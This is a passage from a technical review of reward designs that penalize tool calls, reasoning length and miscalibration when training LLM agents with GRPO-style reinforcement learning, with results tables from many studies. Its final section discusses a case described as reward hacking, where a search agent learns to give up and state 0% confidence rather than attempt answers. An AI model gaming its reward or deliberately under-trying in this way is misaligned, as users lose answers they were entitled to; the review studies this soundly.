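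LightSearcher has a second ingredient. During training, a language model compares good and bad trajectories and writes advice, which goes into the agent's prompt along with an example of a successful attempt. Lan and colleagues report 39.6% fewer searches than ReSearch, a baseline with no price on searches, at similar accuracy across four question sets. That figure mixes the effects of the penalty and the advice. Their tests on HotpotQA with a 7B model separate the two:

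| Training | F1 | Judged correct (%) | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 51.3 | 63.1 | 2.16 |
| Penalty only | 49.3 | 58.1 | 1.03 |
| Advice and example only | 54.5 | 65.3 | 2.06 |
| Both | 54.1 | 64.2 | 1.62 |

On its own, the penalty halved the number of searches and lowered judged accuracy by five points, or one right answer lost for every 23 searches removed. Added to the advice, it removed about a fifth of the searches and lowered accuracy by one point. The advice, which explained how to search well and made the agent less cautious, therefore contributed a good deal to removing searches with little loss of accuracy in this setting.

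### Charging more on easy tasks

Fang and Sun measure calls against the agent's limit of four instead of against the record. The penalty for n calls is proportional to sin(πn/8). They define a task's difficulty as the share of the group's attempts that fail. The penalty applies only to correct attempts at tasks with a difficulty below 0.8, which includes any task the agent solves more than a fifth of the time.

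The experiments use 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models trained to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. The baseline is ordinary GRPO, and accuracy is averaged over 16 attempts per problem. The tests range from hard to easy, and the easiest is GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems.

| Test | 3B accuracy (%) | 3B calls | 7B accuracy (%) | 7B calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.3 → 29.2 | 2.52 → 1.63 | 33.8 → 37.1 | 2.02 → 1.45 |
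| AIME 2025 | 24.2 → 23.8 | 2.58 → 2.01 | 27.1 → 27.3 | 2.01 → 1.57 |
| AMC 2023 | 60.2 → 58.0 | 2.02 → 1.35 | 74.7 → 72.3 | 1.44 → 1.02 |
| GSM8K | 86.5 → 87.1 | 1.19 → 0.22 | 91.0 → 92.8 | 0.83 → 0.02 |

The 7B agent almost stopped running code for primary-school arithmetic, but cut its calls on AIME by only 22% to 28%. A well-set penalty on tool calls should produce this pattern, since a call adds little to the chance of success on a problem the agent can solve without code. The loss in success came on AMC, which is of intermediate difficulty, where both models dropped by a little over two points.

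Fang and Sun also tested the agents with the interpreter switched off. Their agent beat the baseline by 4.8 points on AIME 2024, so it had learned to do more of the work without the interpreter.

The number of searches fell much less. With a 3B model and the same settings, the average fell from 1.00 to 0.95 searches per question, while accuracy rose from 30.0% to 31.3%. Fang and Sun suggest two reasons. They stopped training early, after 200 steps, because longer runs tend to break down, and factual questions need outside information more than mathematics problems need code. The second reason is plausible because a model can learn to multiply without a calculator but can't work out a date it never learned.

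### Charging for money and time

Counting tool calls gives a web search the same weight as a request to a large model. That would make no sense for the 8-billion-parameter agent that Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained in *ToolOrchestra*, because many of its tools are themselves language models, from small mathematics models to OpenAI's GPT-5. Its reward depends on success, monetary cost, elapsed time and the user's preferences among tools, and is 0 if the agent fails the task.

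Su and colleagues rescale each cost within the group of attempts at a task, so that the cheapest attempt scores 1 and the most expensive scores 0. Attempts that cost 10, 20 and 50 cents score 1, 0.75 and 0, and so do attempts that cost 10, 11 and 14 cents. As with GRPO's division by the spread, saving a few cents can raise the score as much as saving far more.

| Agent | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-bench | Cost (cents) | Time (minutes) |
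|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| Untrained 8B model, all tools | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| Trained 8B model, all tools | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

(Cost and time are averages over the first two tests, which pose expert-level questions and questions that require several documents. The third simulates customer service.)

The trained agent outperformed the untrained version of the same model and cost a third as much to run. The untrained model relied heavily on GPT-5, while the trained one spread its requests more evenly. But these baselines are prompted models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the cost terms from that of reinforcement learning as a whole.

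### Free calls up to a budget

All the rewards so far charge mainly for successful attempts. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, charge failures as well, but only for calls beyond a budget. They built 20 simulated services, such as a bank and a calendar, and generated tasks with a known list of required calls. If the list has g calls, the budget B is g plus half of g, rounded up. Beyond it, the agent loses

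0.15 × 0.5 × (n − B)/B

A task with four required calls has a budget of six. An agent that makes twelve calls loses 0.075 out of a maximum reward of 1.3. The rest of the reward gives partial credit for valid calls, completing the required steps in order, and choosing the right tools and arguments. An agent therefore gains nothing by giving up early, because calls within the budget aren't penalized and skipping a required call loses credit.

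They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with three versions of the penalty to test the slack. BFCL Multi-Turn and T-Eval measure how well a model uses tools.

| Penalty | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| On every call beyond the required number | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| On calls beyond the budget with slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |

On the first two tests, a penalty without slack was worse than no penalty. This fits the idea that agents need some calls to explore. The evidence is shaky, however. Removing the slack had an effect of 6.6 points, but when Abdelaziz and colleagues generated the training tasks with a different model, the BFCL score fell by 6.4 points, and they describe the results of that comparison as within noise. They also report scores but not calls saved, so we can't tell how many calls the budget removed.

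### Added, multiplied or kept apart

Wang and colleagues first tried adding their efficiency factor to the success reward, then chose to multiply the two instead. With addition, the agent could earn more by making fewer calls even when its answer was wrong. LightSearcher also adds its efficiency term but avoids this problem by applying it only to correct answers. The most important design choice is whether to reward efficiency when the agent fails.

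Multiplication doesn't always prevent that. In one version of OTC-PO, a wrong answer in the right format earns a small format reward, which is also multiplied by the efficiency factor. Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable because right answers earn so much more. But in a group with no right answers, the attempts' rewards could differ only because of the efficiency factor. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group, so it would then give that difference full weight.

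Yan and colleagues' method, HDPO, goes further by calculating separate advantages for success and efficiency, with efficiency compared only among correct attempts. A correct attempt with n tool calls gets an efficiency score of 1/(n + 1), and the efficiency advantage has a weight of 0.15. They used HDPO to train Metis, an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and can run code or search. They report that tool use fell from 98% with standard GRPO to 2% with HDPO, while accuracy rose.

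Such a large drop is plausible for questions about images, since a model can answer many of them from the image alone. But the penalty wasn't the only influence on Metis. Metis was also prompted to make as few unnecessary calls as possible, and its example transcripts leave out questions that the original model could reliably answer without tools.

Yan and colleagues also varied the efficiency weight. These are three of their five tests:

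| Efficiency weight | V* Bench | CharXiv, reasoning | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7 | 51.0 | 76.9 |
| 0.10 | 88.0 | 52.7 | 77.4 |
| 0.15 | 91.1 | 54.1 | 78.0 |
| 0.20 | 87.4 | 51.5 | 77.2 |

A moderate weight improved accuracy, perhaps because unneeded tool outputs distract the model. But the comparison has no run with a single combined reward, so it doesn't test the central claim that separate signals work better.

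Fang and Sun did run a test of that kind. They too compute separate advantages for success and efficiency, but they cap the size of the efficiency advantage at just under the size of the success advantage, plus a constant. The difference matters when nearly every attempt succeeds. If 15 of 16 attempts are correct, 14 with one call and one with three, the three-call attempt has a success advantage of 0.26. Under HDPO, its efficiency advantage is −3.74, or −0.56 after weighting, so training discourages a correct answer. With Fang and Sun's cap, the total stays slightly above zero if the constant is small enough.

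The 1.5B agent scored 33.3% on AIME 2024 and 26.7% on AIME 2025 with the cap, compared with 30.0% and 20.0% when the penalty was part of a single reward. These differences amount to one problem in 2024 and two in 2025. The training curves are stronger evidence for the cap, because the single-reward run broke down near step 1,100 while the capped run stayed stable.

The timing of the penalty may also matter. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training can discourage an agent from exploring its tools, so that it learns to avoid them. HDPO is partly protected against this because its efficiency signal is zero until at least two attempts in a group succeed.

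### How much depends on the baseline

The percentage of tool calls a method removes depends on how many unnecessary calls the baseline made, and different teams get different baselines from the same training method. Wang and colleagues' 3B Search-R1 agent, trained with GRPO, made 1.43 searches per NQ question, while Fang and Sun's made 1.00, with accuracy within about a point. OTC-PO reduced searches to 1.01, which is 29% fewer than the first baseline but no fewer than the second.

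Comparisons between rival methods are even weaker evidence. Fang and Sun write that OTC-PO consistently loses accuracy, by 14.2% in their example, and that AdaTIR does not. That 14.2% loss amounts to one AIME problem. Their OTC-PO figures match those published by Wang and colleagues, whose agents could make up to three calls. AdaTIR was limited to one call and started from a different version of the model. Lan and colleagues used OTC-PO as a baseline and found that it searched less than LightSearcher but was less accurate. This agrees with the 3B PPO results, although researchers have little reason to tune a rival's method well.

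The tasks also limit the conclusions. Wang and colleagues allowed three or four calls per question, so their reductions were mostly from two or three calls to one. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls, many of them to check its work, and results on trivia questions are poor evidence about which of those calls it could drop.

Extrapolating to larger models is also unsafe. When Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter agent with OTC-PO, the agent's tool use collapsed. Wang and colleagues had expected the method to save more tool calls as models grow, because their 7B baselines searched more than their 3B ones.

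## Experiments: training runs that collapsed under a penalty

A penalty on effort can make training collapse instead of just trading a few right answers for fewer calls. In some runs, the agent stopped calling tools altogether, and in others, a model cut its reasoning so short that it failed problems it used to solve. Researchers have proposed a mechanism for most of these failures, but few of their experiments isolate that mechanism.

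### A 27B agent that stopped calling tools

The clearest case of an agent's call count collapsing dates from November 2026, when Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters using OTC-PO. This method multiplies the reward for success by a factor that falls as the agent makes more calls. The agents could make up to 20 calls on questions that need several searches. After step 300 of 500, the 27B agent's average fell to 0.01 calls per trajectory. The 4B and 9B agents did not collapse.

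When Ye and colleagues trained the 27B agent for 1,000 steps instead, it again stopped calling tools. Its success rate on the training tasks also fell, so it had not just learned to answer from memory.

A checkpoint from before the collapse did well on GAIA, with 52.1% success and 5.57 calls per question, compared with 51.3% and 10.66 for the untrained model. But on 2WikiMultihopQA, where most questions require combining two facts, it answered only 66.8% correctly, compared with about 80% for the untrained model. The agent was therefore already skipping searches it needed on short questions.

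GRPO can do little for an agent that has collapsed. At an average of 0.01 calls per trajectory, at most 8% of groups of eight trajectories contain a call. The other groups contain no searches, so they provide no evidence that searching would have earned more.

### Why a moving reference point may contribute

OTC-PO's standard is the fewest tool calls in any correct attempt at a question so far. It can fall but never rise, and one lucky guess without any tool calls sets it to zero. Ye and colleagues consider this drift a weakness and use a reference that is fixed before training starts.

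The penalty for a first search is small. If the formula used their limit of 20 calls, a correct answer after one search would earn 0.99 times the reward of a lucky guess. But if all eight attempts at a question succeed, four from memory and four after one search, GRPO gives the guesses an advantage of +1 and the searches −1, because it divides by the spread of rewards. The 1% penalty then discourages searching as strongly as a success-only reward discourages wrong answers when half the attempts fail. The agent could learn to skip searches on questions it can guess, and then skip them on questions it can't.

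This account would fit the difference between model sizes, since a larger model guesses right more often. But Ye and colleagues also used a higher learning rate at 27B (1 × 10⁻⁵, against 6 × 10⁻⁶ for the smaller models), which may have contributed to the difference. The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because their own method stayed stable at 27B with the same rate. However, that method differs from OTC-PO in several ways besides the fixed reference, and they did not train OTC-PO with a fixed reference, so the moving reference is a plausible but unproven contributor to the collapse.

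### When zero calls is what the reward asks for

An agent can also stop calling tools because the penalty makes that the best policy. *Learning When to Use Tools*, a Stanford course project by Srinivasan, illustrates this in a toy environment. The agent is a network with about 6,000 parameters, not a language model. Without tools, it succeeds on about 90% of easy tasks, 50% of medium tasks and 10% of hard ones. With the right tools, it almost always succeeds.

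| Price per call | Accuracy | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 | 1.29 |
| 0.10 | 0.975 | 0.81 |
| 0.30 | 0.925 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.727 | 0.22 |
| 1.00 | 0.535 | 0.00 |

The stopping rule from the theory predicts some of these choices closely. About 30% of the tasks need two calls, and the rest need one. With a penalty of 0.30 per call, a medium task justifies one call, which adds 0.50 to the chance of success, but not two, which carry a total penalty of 0.60. The network should therefore average about 0.70 calls on medium tasks, and it averaged 0.71. With a penalty of 1.00, no call is worth making even on hard tasks, so the network maximised its reward by learning to make none.

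The 27B collapse looks different because, under the same assumption about the formula, four calls would have cut the reward for a right answer by only about 10%. On questions that need searching, never searching was probably far from the best policy available.

### Penalizing the length of wrong answers

The most systematic experiment on collapse concerns reasoning tokens, not tool calls. Lee and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, using GRPO with groups of 16 for 1,200 steps. Every run in their main comparison gave right answers a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity. The runs differed only in β, the weight of a length term for wrong answers.

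In the paper, a run counts as collapsed when average reasoning length falls below a threshold (500 tokens for MATH-500) and accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 or more consecutive steps. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, with average total tokens in brackets. These totals include the final written answer, so they don't show when reasoning alone fell below the threshold.

| Step | β = 0, first run | β = 0, second run | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
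|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8 (5,553) | 88.8 (5,553) | 88.8 (5,553) | 88.8 (5,553) | 88.8 (5,553) |
| 400 | 88.6 (4,678) | 87.8 (2,778) | 87.8 (2,879) | 88.0 (3,366) | 86.8 (3,874) |
| 800 | 87.0 (2,977) | 67.8 (970) | 65.4 (1,005) | 62.8 (832) | 82.8 (1,812) |
| 1,200 | 84.4 (2,255) | 59.6 (591) | 65.8 (901) | 61.8 (991) | 66.2 (1,453) |

All three runs with a non-zero β collapsed, even at β = 0.01, one thirtieth of the weight on the brevity bonus. Lee and colleagues conclude that a length penalty on wrong answers is a primary cause of collapse. But one of the two runs with β = 0 also collapsed, and it ended with the lowest accuracy of all. If β had no effect and four of the five runs collapsed at random, the survivor would still be one of the two β = 0 runs 40% of the time. The surviving run was stable only on MATH-500. On OlympiadBench, a harder set of 674 problems, its accuracy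 was 33.2%, compared with 55.3% for the original model.

In their wider comparison, all eight methods that they class as applying a continuous length signal to wrong answers collapsed, as did one of the six others. But the formulas they print don't fit this classification. In the β runs, the deduction for a wrong answer is β(1 − length/limit), which is largest for short wrong answers, while their explanation assumes that it grows with length. If the training code matches the printed formula, β encouraged longer wrong answers and their mechanism can't explain the collapse. Another collapsed method, GRPO-LEAD, gives every wrong answer −1 whatever its length.

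One run fits the explanation. It subtracted up to 0.3 for length from right and wrong answers alike, and ended at 68.0% accuracy with 561 tokens. But it also rewarded shorter right answers, as did every collapsed run with a published formula. Steady pressure to shorten right answers may therefore be enough to cause a collapse, and penalties on wrong answers may make one more likely.

### Agents that give up on tools early

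At the start of training, an agent may write poor queries or misread the results. Its calls then add little to its chance of success, while a penalty lowers the reward immediately. If the agent stops making calls, it never practises using them well enough to make them worthwhile. *Learning When Not to Act* presents this effect of strong early penalties as a possibility, not a measured result.

Agents can abandon tools early for other reasons. In *ParaVT* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about videos, tool use under GRPO fell from 2.5 calls per trajectory to zero by step 7. Penalizing the agent for skipping tools kept it calling them. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent rewarded only for accuracy stayed near one call per task. An agent first trained on tool use in a separate stage made three to five calls, even though its later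 reward contained no bonus for calls.

Tool use can decline in a successful training run. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), tool use by visual agents fell towards zero under standard reinforcement learning while accuracy rose. Training without tools from the start gave lower final accuracy, so the early calls had helped the model learn. This suggests that penalizing tool calls early in training could do harm even if the finished agent hardly needs its tools. A bonus that raised tool use to 100% brought only marginal gains.

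*Learning When Not to Act* avoids strong early pressure by tying the penalty to the agent's success rate on each task. It multiplies the reward by

d + (1 − d) × efficiency

where d is the share of attempts that fail, and efficiency falls from 1 towards 0 as the agent makes more calls than the shortest correct attempt. If 15 of 16 attempts fail, extra calls can remove at most 1/16 of the reward. The full penalty applies only when every attempt succeeds. At least two attempts in each group must also work without tools, which shows whether the agent needs them.

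Compared with GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, this method reduced tool calls on four sets of factual questions from 2.87 to 2.08 and raised the average F1 score from 46.8 to 51.6. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 63.5% with almost no change in calls. The method also gives some tokens more weight in training according to the model's confidence, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gentler penalty.

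### Groups with nothing to compare

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, measured how often all of a group's attempts earn the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal. On mathematics problems without tools, this happened in 28% to 45% of groups with ordinary GRPO. Across 245 training runs, the share of such groups early in training explained 62% of the variance in final accuracy.

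Tool-using agents have the same problem. *TSPO* (2026) found that, throughout training on multi-turn search, every attempt failed in at least 40% of groups. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) also found many uniform groups. Its method saves computation by skipping tasks that the agent has recently solved on every attempt, and it updates the list of skipped tasks during training because a skipped task may become informative later.

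If a penalty on tool calls also applies to failed runs, it breaks these ties in favour of the failure with the fewest calls. The measure that He and colleagues propose would not detect this, since it counts groups with identical rewards and the penalty makes the rewards differ. It would detect the problem only after the agent had stopped calling tools and the ties had returned.

To get a signal from tied groups, He and colleagues add invented rewards when they calculate the group's average and spread. With one invented reward, each attempt in a group of eight gets an advantage of −0.35 if all eight fail and +0.35 if all eight succeed. Adding invented rewards cut the share of tied groups by 58% to 63% and raised accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points. However, an invented reward doesn't come from an actual trajectory, so in a failed group the model learns to avoid what it did without seeing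 anything better.

### Search agents that collapse without a price

A training run with a penalty can also collapse for reasons unrelated to the penalty. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained search agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters, rewarding only correct answers. With plain GRPO, all four models collapsed within 300 steps, and the reward dropped to zero.

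They trace the failure to penalizing good searches inside failed attempts. By step 140 of one run, about 60% of wrong trajectories began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct trajectory. Because the whole trajectory shares one negative advantage, training makes that good first search less likely along with the wrong answer. As the model assigns lower probabilities to its own text, the updates get larger and lower the probabilities further, until the model writes nonsense.

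In the 3B runs, the number of valid searches stayed nearly constant while this happened, whereas the 27B agent stopped searching. A developer who sees the reward fall should therefore check the call count before blaming the penalty.

The remedy is an extra training term that resists any drop in the probability of actions from attempts with average or better rewards. At a weight of 0.01, it delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220. At 0.2, it prevented the collapse, and the 7B base model averaged 0.480 on seven question sets, up from 0.350 for the best GRPO checkpoint before a collapse.

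### How CARE-PO tries to prevent collapse

Ye and colleagues built CARE-PO so that an agent gains nothing by saving calls without finding evidence. The reward is

R = V × [1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ(1 − u))]

u = charged calls/B + (1 − share of evidence found)

The value V is 1 for a right answer and, for a wrong answer, the share of evidence found times a small partial credit. B is the task's reference budget. An exact repeat of an earlier call counts twice. Tanh stays between −1 and 1.

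The budget and the list of evidence come from a successful trajectory in an existing dataset. Before training, a language model reduces this trajectory to its essential steps and lists the facts that the tools had to supply. A second prompt checks that the budget isn't too low. The 300 training tasks have budgets of three to five calls, while the original trajectories used seven to twelve.

The agent also receives an effort setting in its prompt. With low effort, γ is 1.5, so calls near the budget carry 2.25 times the penalty that they do with high effort, where γ is 1/1.5. High effort also gives more partial credit. These are the rewards for a task with a budget of four:

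| Attempt | Low effort | No setting | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 2 calls, all evidence found | 1.32 | 1.23 | 1.16 |
| Right, 4 calls, all evidence found | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right, 8 calls, all evidence found | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Right, no calls, no evidence found | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, 4 calls, half the evidence found | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Wrong, no calls, no evidence found | 0 | 0 | 0 |

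A lucky guess earns less than an efficient search, whereas under OTC-PO a lucky guess earns the maximum.

Finally, Ye and colleagues add the successful trajectory from the dataset to each group of eight attempts by the agent. If all eight attempts guess wrongly without a search, GRPO would normally provide no training signal. With the added trajectory, each guess gets an advantage of −0.35, as with an invented reward, but the successful search gets +2.83, so training also reinforces the search. When the added trajectory scores below average, they set its advantage to zero so that training never discourages it.

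In the 1,000-step run at 27B, the CARE-PO agent settled at about three calls per trajectory and made no calls in fewer than 1% of trajectories. It's unclear which part of CARE-PO prevented the collapse. Removing the missing-evidence charge from u at 9B left success unchanged and raised calls from 3.42 to 4.00, but the 9B agent hadn't collapsed under OTC-PO either. No experiment tested the added trajectory separately.

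### What CARE-PO gained and lost

The next table gives success rates on GAIA, with calls per question in brackets. The 27B result for OTC-PO comes from the checkpoint before the collapse.

| Model | Untrained | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5% (8.27) | 28.1% (4.14) | 31.9% (5.01) | 31.9% (7.60) |
| 9B | 40.2% (8.26) | 40.6% (5.01) | 39.8% (3.42) | 43.8% (4.44) |
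| 27B | 51.3% (10.66) | 52.1% (5.57) | 57.4% (5.20) | 54.7% (6.12) |

CARE-PO reduced calls at every model size, and success fell only at 9B with low effort, by an insignificant 0.4 points. The effort setting worked less well, since high effort succeeded more often than low effort only at 9B. At 4B, high effort used 2.6 more calls for the same success rate, and at 27B it used more calls and succeeded less often.

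At 9B, more than half of the reduction in tool calls came from reaching the 20-call limit less often. The untrained model reached the limit in 15.6% of trajectories and almost always failed in them, while the trained agent with low effort reached it in 1.4%. A language-model judge classed 58% of the eliminated calls as repeats and 21% as necessary.

The 9B agent's success rate fell on shorter questions it had not trained on. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it fell from 75.8% to 70.4% with high effort and 63.2% with low effort. On Bamboogle, another set of two-step questions, the low-effort agent averaged half a call per question and got about 43% right, while the untrained model got more than 60%. The 9B agent's success fell on all four held-out sets, but the 4B and 27B agents' success did not fall significantly on any of them. Ye and colleagues point out that most of these questions need only two steps,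 so few calls can be removed without losing necessary ones.

OTC-PO collapsed at 27B, but at 9B it remained stable and gave the better trade-off on short questions. It answered 70.6% of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions with an average of 2.24 calls, and it had the best score on all four held-out sets by the paper's combined measure of success and calls.

### Correct-only bonuses and delayed penalties

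Applying the penalty only to successful attempts removes the incentive to fail quickly, but the second β = 0 run shows that it doesn't guarantee stability. Lee and colleagues' method, ACOER, therefore adjusts the weight of the brevity bonus during training. The weight starts at 0.02 and grows by 2% at a time while accuracy holds. If accuracy falls by two points or more over 100 steps, the weight shrinks by 5% at a time.

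ACOER reached 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, compared with the original model's 88.8% with 5,553. Accuracy on OlympiadBench stayed at 55.3%, but on the hardest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels it fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. The method compares an answer's length with 85% of the model's recent average for correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. Ye and colleagues avoid moving reference points like this one, but the ACOER run shows that they don't always lead to collapse. This was a single run, though, and one of two runs with a fixed brevity bonus also avoided collapse.

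Another option is to delay the penalty until the model has stopped improving. In *Not All Tokens Matter*, Liu and colleagues fit a line to recent training accuracy. While the line rises steeply enough, a wrong answer loses less reward if it contains more meaningful reasoning. Once accuracy levels off, the method penalizes that reasoning instead, and the penalty grows with every training step. It penalizes filler words throughout training.

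Delaying the penalty protects early exploration, but it can't rule out a late collapse. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, every run still had at least 86.8% accuracy at step 400, and the failures came later. The delayed scheme ends with a growing length penalty on wrong answers, the kind Lee and colleagues warn against. However, the scheme mainly uses PPO, which doesn't divide by the spread within each group as GRPO does.

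### Plain truncation with different optimizer settings

A simpler penalty may be enough if the training algorithm handles it well. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, gave a reward of 0 to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens and had no other length penalty. With standard GRPO, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model fell steadily on AIME 2024. They then changed three settings:

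- **Batch-wise scaling:** they divided by the spread of rewards across the whole batch instead of within each group. Accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around 3% higher than with GRPO at a similar length.
- **Looser clipping:** they let a single update raise the probability of unlikely words by more. The usual limit often blocked words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", with which a model starts a new line of reasoning.
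- **Discarding uniform groups:** they replaced groups whose 16 answers all earned 0 or all earned 1. Nearly half the groups earned all zeros at the start, mostly because the answers were too long. Without this step, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit.

With all three changes, the model scored 55.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.4% before training, and its average answer across five mathematics tests shrank from 7,747 tokens to 2,405. More elaborate length penalties under the same settings changed the balance between accuracy and length but did not improve the trade-off. The researchers conclude that the optimizer matters more than the design of the penalty.

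That conclusion understates what truncation contributes. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so truncation never rewards a quick failure over a slow one. It also doesn't reward shortening right answers that are already below the limit. The settings weren't always enough to preserve accuracy. On an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the recipe cut length by 55% but lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the public training data. They recovered the lost accuracy, and kept most of the reduction in length, by scaling down the largest weight changes and adding only those to the original model.

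All of these results concern reasoning tokens. The nearest equivalent for tool calls would be a hard limit, with a reward of 0 for any attempt that exceeds it. This would discourage the endless loops whose removal accounted for much of CARE-PO's saving with the 9B model, but an agent would still have no reason to skip a useless search while under the limit.

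## Experiments: what confidence rewards did to agents and models

Search agents can be badly overconfident even without a confidence reward. Xuan and colleagues compared three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. One answered from memory, one was prompted to use a tool, and one was trained to use it with a success-only reward. The table shows their average stated confidence on questions that all three got wrong.

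| Test | Tool | From memory | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (NQ) | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| AIME 2024 | Code interpreter | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |

On NQ, search raised accuracy from 15.5% to 43.1%, but it also made the agent more confident in the answers it still got wrong. On AIME, a code interpreter made the agent less confident in its wrong answers, though its confidence in them was still far too high at 0.868. Both shifts appear with prompting alone, so success-based training isn't their only cause.

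Xuan and colleagues' explanation is that programs expose errors more plainly than search results do. The pilot can't confirm this because it used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) supports the part about search. In its tests, search improved accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0% on average but made models 12.8% worse at declining unanswerable ones.

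### Better calibration, half the right answers

Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents with GRPO under several rewards. The table shows the 3B agent's results on NQ. The last column, accuracy minus the Brier score, is the average reward the agent would earn under RLCR (k = 1).

| Training reward | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Average RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
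| Success only | 43.1 | 0.528 | 0.519 | 0.600 | −0.09 |
| Brier weight k = 1 (RLCR) | 22.3 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.941 | 0.13 |
| Brier weight k = 1/3 | 44.5 | 0.307 | 0.313 | 0.677 | 0.13 |
| MSCR | 45.5 | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.699 | 0.15 |

With k = 1, the agent has excellent scores on every measure of confidence, but its accuracy is about half that of the others. Its scores suggest that it only ever stated 0% or 100% confidence, since calibration error and Brier score are equal when an agent does this. If so, its AUROC of 0.941 means that it was almost never right when it said 0%. It would have said 100% on about 31% of the questions, with 71% of those right, and 0% on the rest. The same pattern reproduces its figures on HotpotQA and on SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions outside the training data.

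The model could answer some of those 69%, since the success-only agent must have answered at least 17% of them correctly to reach 43.1% overall. The figures don't show whether the k = 1 agent wrote "unknown", guessed carelessly or failed to finish with a proper answer.

Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the agent settled on a policy that earned less RLCR reward than trying to solve the tasks would have. It averaged 0.13, and would have averaged 0.19 if it had matched the success-only agent's accuracy and reported 43% confidence every time. Across three models and three test sets, the MSCR agent earned more RLCR reward than the RLCR-trained agent in seven of nine comparisons.

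| Model | Test | Success only | k = 1 | k = 1/3 | MSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | NQ | 43.1 | 22.3 | 44.5 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HotpotQA | 27.4 | 24.3 | 28.5 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SimpleQA-verified | 34.8 | 21.2 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | NQ | 45.7 | 28.5 | 44.2 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | HotpotQA | 46.6 | 36.6 | 45.0 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | SimpleQA-verified | 42.2 | 33.1 | 40.1 | 41.8 |
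| Qwen2.5 7B | NQ | 61.1 | 65.2 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HotpotQA | 54.8 | 48.7 | 52.8 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SimpleQA-verified | 40.7 | 24.4 | 40.5 | 40.9 |

Accuracy fell with k = 1 in every case except the 7B agent on NQ. With MSCR, any drop was less than one percentage point.

MSCR's weakness is calibration. Its Brier score of 0.303 for the 3B agent on NQ is worse than the 0.248 the agent would have scored by stating 45.5% confidence every time. Its AUROC of 0.699 is still higher than the 0.600 from success-only training, so the agent got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

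The improvement only partly carried over to live web search, where the 3B agent's AUROC was higher than with success-only training (0.823 versus 0.659) but the 4B agent's was lower (0.765 versus 0.825). With a code interpreter, MSCR lowered the 3B agent's calibration error from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on AIME 2024. Code tools may therefore reduce overconfidence but still leave much of it on hard problems.

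### Why a safe reward might go wrong

Xuan and colleagues attribute the accuracy loss to an overlap in RLCR's reward, which gives both right and wrong answers 0 when confidence is zero. The flatness of p² near zero is another way to describe this overlap.

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent that is never right and always reports 0% confidence is stuck in that behavior when the reward weights success and the Brier score equally, but not when success has more weight (k below 1).

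The trap explains why an agent would stay at zero, and overconfidence at the start of training could explain how it gets there. If the 3B agent gets 34% of its answers right, as the prompted version did on NQ, and always says 90%, its average reward under RLCR is −0.19. Giving up, by answering wrongly with 0% confidence, earns 0, which is above that average, so GRPO reinforces it. With k = 1/3, the same overconfident agent averages +0.16, so giving up is below average. Saying 34% would earn an average of 0.12 under RLCR, which is better than giving up, but the agent has to find that policy before it stops trying.

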